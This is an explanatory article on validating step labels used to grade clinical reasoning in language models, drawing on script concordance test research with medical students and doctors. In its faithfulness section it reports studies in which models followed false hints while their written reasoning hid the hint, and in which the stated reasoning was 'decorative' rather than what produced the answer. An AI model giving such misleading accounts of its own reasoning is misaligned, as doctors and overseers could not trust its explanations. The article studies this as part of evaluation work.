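| Internal structure | Do the questions rank people consistently? | Measure how much labels vary between cases, doctors and panels |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores rise with experience and agree with other measures? | Compare labels with doctors' ratings and with results on real cases |
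| Consequences | Does using the test improve learning? | Compare the model's answers before and after training |

The review found reasonable support for content and internal structure. The support for content came from the clear guidelines that test writers have. Evidence on response processes and educational consequences was weak.

For language models, content deserves at least as much attention as the other headings. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a study in which Ismail and colleagues scored models on five difficult cases using 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential to safety. Labels that mostly covered easy steps would give these models high scores despite their poor results on the safety criteria.

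The same review cites work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and the ranking of models could reverse between the two. So agreement between step labels and exam scores is poor evidence that the labels predict how a model handles patients.

### Reading the reasons behind the answers

The educational researcher Clarence Kreiter objected that nobody had firmly shown that examinees answer SCT questions by interpreting clinical data. Wan, Tor and Hudson tested this in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (2020) by having 209 Australian medical students type their reasons before choosing each answer. The students gave 2,695 answers to 38 questions, and a panel of 15 supplied the answer key.

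| Credit earned | Answers | Reasoning judged |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | Sound in 1,673 (99.6%) |
| Partial | 700 | Sound in 696 (99.4%) |
| None | 315 | Faulty in 312 (99.0%) |

These results are strong evidence that students rarely earned credit by accident on these questions, but weaker evidence about contested steps, because the school had already rewritten or dropped every question that split its panel. One author also did all the coding, using categories that combined the quality of the reasoning with the credit earned. That coder may have been generous, since even experts in the physiotherapy study described earlier gave inconsistent or incomplete reasons for 11% of their answers.

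Reading the reasons also exposed a bad question. A 45-year-old man had had upper abdominal pain for three days, and the new finding was that antacids relieved it. The panel most often answered that this made an endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach) much less appropriate. Some students assumed that the pain kept coming back, sensibly answered that an endoscopy was more appropriate, and scored zero. The school then added to the question that the man had never had such pain before. Wan and colleagues write that a significant number of students made this assumption, yet they count only three soundly reasoned answers in the whole study that scored zero because no expert had chosen them. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the true rate of unfair zeros may be higher than the table shows.

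For step labels, two doctors should read a sample of the panel's reasons without seeing the ratings. The sample should include questions on which the panel was divided. The two doctors' agreement should be corrected for chance, as *A rubric landscape* recommends for all such ratings.

### Scores that rise with experience

If a script concordance test measures clinical reasoning, experienced doctors should outscore beginners. In the radiation oncology test by Lambert and colleagues, medical students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and specialists 76.7. Senior residents scored 76.5 and junior residents 68.9.

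The gap between students and residents is large, but almost any test of the subject would have produced one. The students had just heard a lecture on radiation oncology, and only four had clinical experience in it. The specialists also had a small advantage, because they were the panel and their votes counted when the researchers compared the three groups. The researchers had also removed three specialists with unusually low scores.

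Experience made less difference in general practice. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019), in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, gave the same 40 questions to three groups:

| Group | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year students | 105 | 64.9 |
| Junior doctors training in general practice | 19 | 68.4 |
| Experienced general practitioners | 13 | 70.4 |
| Scoring panel of specialists | 17 | 79.4 |

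The general practitioners scored significantly higher than the students, while the junior doctors did not differ significantly from either group. The bottom row is more worrying because the panel scored nine points higher than the experienced general practitioners, who scored only five and a half points higher than the students. Part of the nine-point gap may come from panel members' own votes and part from their specialist knowledge. Either way, resembling the people who wrote the key raised scores on this test more than years of practice did.

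Wan and colleagues also followed students from five cohorts, whose average score rose from 64.0 in their third year to 68.9 in their fourth. But they cite another Australian school where sixth-year students scored lower than fifth-years. The sixth-years had less practice with the format, and their test didn't count, so familiarity and effort can outweigh an extra year of training.

The same score can also mean different things in different subjects. Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, gave about 520 students in Lille SCTs and short-answer cases, both marked out of 20. In cardiology the students averaged 13.5 on the SCTs and 11.4 on the short answers, but in gynaecology they averaged 10.8 and 11.4. Each examination had only three SCTs, so the choice of cases could explain the reversal. Even so, a developer can't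 assume that a score of 70 on one set of labels means the same as 70 on another.

### Why a high alpha is not enough

Most reports on SCT reliability rely on Cronbach's alpha. *The validity and reliability of script concordance test in otolaryngology residency training* found an alpha of 0.80 and cites earlier studies with values from 0.74 to 0.90. In 2013, Lineberry and colleagues objected that such studies had generally ignored differences between panels, differences between members of the same panel, and changes in people's answers between occasions. Because these are all sources of error, they called claims of acceptable reliability premature.

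Alpha misses these errors because researchers calculate it from one group's answers on one day, scored with one key. It measures whether the questions rank examinees consistently under that key. Doctors at another hospital might write a different key that changes the ranking, and both keys could still produce a high alpha. The comparison by Peyrony and colleagues showed that individual scores can move by several points when the panel changes.

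An answering habit unrelated to reasoning can raise alpha. For example, someone who avoids the ends of the scale does so on every question, which makes the scores more consistent but no better as measures of reasoning.

Alpha also depends on who takes the test. The 0.90 for radiation oncology seems to cover students, residents and specialists together, and people who differ that much are easy to rank consistently. If measurement error was the same size in every group, alpha would have been about 0.7 among the students alone and only 0.5 among the specialists. A developer choosing between several strong models faces the same problem as someone ranking the specialists. The researchers also dropped 20 of the 90 questions before calculating alpha, mostly or entirely because those questions fitted poorly with the rest.

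### Separating cases, doctors and panels

A generalisability study measures each source of variation separately. Suppose 15 doctors at each of three hospitals answer one question about each of 60 cases, and every doctor answers 20 of the questions again a month later. That makes 3,600 answers, or 120 hours at two minutes each.

The analyst then splits up the variation in the ratings. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{case}}$ be the real variation between cases, which the labels are supposed to capture. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{panel}}$ be the variation between hospitals' typical ratings of the same case, and $\sigma^2_{\text{doctor}}$ the variation between doctors at one hospital. If a label is the average rating from $h$ hospitals with $d$ doctors each, its reliability is

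$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{panel}}}{h}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{doctor}}}{hd}}$$

With invented values of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.60 for the three variances, the results would be:

| Panel | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 doctors at one hospital | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 60 doctors at one hospital | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 5 doctors at each of three hospitals | 0.07 | 0.87 |

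In this example, spreading 15 doctors over three hospitals helps more than quadrupling the panel at one. If hospitals agreed closely, one large panel at a single hospital would do just as well.

With the repeated answers, the analyst can estimate how much of the apparent variation between doctors is variation within each doctor. This matters because the Argentinian gastroenterologists who answered the same cases nine months apart often contradicted themselves. The average only summarizes the votes, so the analyst should also compare the hospitals' full distributions. Some differences between panels, such as those between specialties, may be legitimate.

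### What does not carry over to models

The most common evidence for SCTs has no direct counterpart in language models, because models don't go through residency. Model size is a poor substitute. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared smaller and larger models from six providers on medical exam questions, and the larger ones scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. But larger models also write better and remember more, so scores that rise with size wouldn't show that the labels measure reasoning.

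It would be better to test the labels on people with different levels of experience. Students, residents and attending physicians can write out their reasoning on the same cases, and labellers who don't know who wrote it can label it exactly as they would a model's. If the attendings don't score higher, the labels probably don't measure what experience teaches. Labels derived from one panel should be tested on attendings from another hospital, given the nine-point advantage panel members had over the general practitioners.

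#### Questions the model has already seen

A model may have trained on the exact examination questions, which a student rarely sees in advance. The script concordance test (SCT) benchmark from *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* is public, so later models may have trained on its questions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for familiarity by asking 12 models to reconstruct 2,576 questions from their answer options alone. The best models reconstructed about a quarter, and the weakest 9.3%. Models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, so familiarity may help, though easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Familiarity can't explain most of any model's score, because each model correctly answered 56% to 71% of all the questions without being able to reconstruct them.

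The test can't distinguish memory from a good guess, and a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a question is new to the model. It also won't work for SCTs, because every question has the same five options. One alternative is to give the model the start of a case and ask for the next sentence. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with published case reports. Researchers read the closest 10% of the model's continuations and found no exact matches. That rules out word-for-word recall of those sentences but not a vaguer memory of the case.

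Newer cases avoid the problem more directly. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from online medical communities. Of the 38 models tested, 84% did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. Memorisation is one possible reason, but giving the models relevant medical documents recovered much of the loss, which suggests that they also lacked recent knowledge. A developer should keep some labelled cases private and add new ones regularly, then check whether any drop in scores remains when the model can look up current guidelines.

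### Did the written steps produce the answer?

SCT researchers can ask students to explain their answers and mostly believe the explanations. A model's written steps, however, may be a plausible explanation for an answer it reached in another way. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *A rubric landscape* found that faithfulness was the least tested part of clinical reasoning, and that only one clinical study had removed evidence to see whether the answer depended on it.

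*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 100 exam questions in up to five steps, and each step had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

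That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a sound argument can survive the loss of one finding. The breathless woman would still need a CT scan if her leg were not swollen. The researchers also conclude that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, which is misleading because all three models became slightly less accurate overall. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

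Their experiment with hints provides stronger evidence. When the prompt falsely hinted that an option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. A labeller reading a chain that didn't mention the hint could not know what had decided the answer.

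Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a larger audit of 14 models, most of them small and all of them now old. They changed a clinically meaningful detail in a question, such as the patient's age, the severity of a condition or whether a symptom was present. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the outcomes were:

| After the change | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
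|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

One edit replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", and the model went on reasoning about the acute kind. The models' reasoning rarely mentioned the new detail, which counts against them, though a model could have taken it into account without writing it down. Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that answer still defensible in 98.5% of them.

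Two other tests didn't depend on what the reasoning mentioned. Deleting, altering or reordering steps in the models' reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, and prompting nine of the models to reason step by step made them no more accurate than prompting for the answer directly. The questions remained visible throughout, and a model can recall a memorized fact without reasoning steps. The results may not hold for current models on long cases where the answer has to be worked out.

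*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) raises another weakness of editing a model's reasoning, for models that read medical images. If the answer changes after an edit, the model may just be following the text it was given, whether or not its own reasoning normally affects its answer.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning decorative but don't call it useless, because a chain that didn't produce the answer can still help a reader check the answer. Labels on such a chain can support the claim that the written steps are sound, but not the claim that the model reasons soundly.

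### Change a finding and watch the answer

A better test of that stronger claim is to change a finding in the patient's case. If the model relies on that finding, its answer should change whenever a doctor's would. This test works even if the model writes no reasoning.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair replaces the findings that distinguish one disease from a close rival, so the correct diagnosis switches to the rival while the rest of the story stays the same. GPT-5 solved 54% of the first cases. On the matching second cases, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time, switched correctly 29% of the time and otherwise named something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis 61% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 43% of the time. Pulmonary embolism was among the diseases with the highest rates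 of this error.

The cases were unusually hard because the researchers chose patients for whom the two diagnoses had been almost equally probable. But the edits were mostly sound, as four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and 96.1% met the required standard. In over 35% of its failures, GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive finding, and a step label on that finding would catch this error.

Good edits are hard to make. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models tried to make small, plausible changes to a case that would switch the answer to a specified alternative, and only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. Most failures didn't change the right answer enough, and about a quarter changed the case too much. Doctors should therefore approve every pair.

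The test also needs edits that should make no difference, or a model that changes its mind at random will look responsive. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added a single phrase to each case, such as a need for an interpreter or a lack of insurance, and left the symptoms and vital signs alone. For the breathless woman, a set of edits might be:

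| Edit | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The operated leg looks normal | The Wells score falls from 9 to 6, and a CT scan remains reasonable |
| The leg looks normal, and she has a high fever, green phlegm and crackles in one lung | Pneumonia leads, the score falls to 3, and a D-dimer test can come before any scan |
| She needs an interpreter | Nothing changes |

In the top row, a model that ignored the leg finding would still order the right scan, so the developer should record the model's stated probabilities as well as its final decision. Giving the panel both versions of the case would also show how large a change in probability to expect.

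### An acceptance checklist

The thresholds marked "published" come from guidance on tests for people, and nobody has shown that they are right for step labels. The others are judgments, and developers should adjust them to the product's risks.

| Check | Accept if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Panel size | At least 10 doctors, or 15 for high-stakes use | Published, for SCTs |
| Coverage | Outside doctors who see only the case name at least 90% of the labelled key decisions | Judgment |
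| Reasons | Two readers who can't see the ratings find at least 90% of the panel's reasons sound | Judgment |
| Separating strong from weak | Average item discrimination of at least 0.30 | Published, for key-feature problems |
| Internal consistency | Alpha of at least 0.8 | Published, for key-feature problems |
| Consistency across hospitals | Reliability of at least 0.8 in a generalisability study | Judgment |
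| Experience | Attendings outside the panel outscore students, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | Direction published, test is judgment |
| Unseen cases | Scores on private, recent cases are at most 5 points lower than on public cases of similar difficulty | Judgment |
| Decisive findings | The answer or probability moves the right way in at least 80% of approved pairs | Judgment |
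| Irrelevant details | The answer changes at most 5 percentage points more often than when the same case is run twice | Judgment |
| Consequences | Doctors who don't know which answers are which prefer those from after training, and dangerous errors don't increase | Judgment |

A developer needs the rows on unseen cases and edited findings to claim that the model reasons soundly, but can skip them if claiming only that the written steps are sound. The developer should set the thresholds before seeing any results and test enough cases to tell whether the results meet them. With 100 edited pairs, for example, an observed success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.
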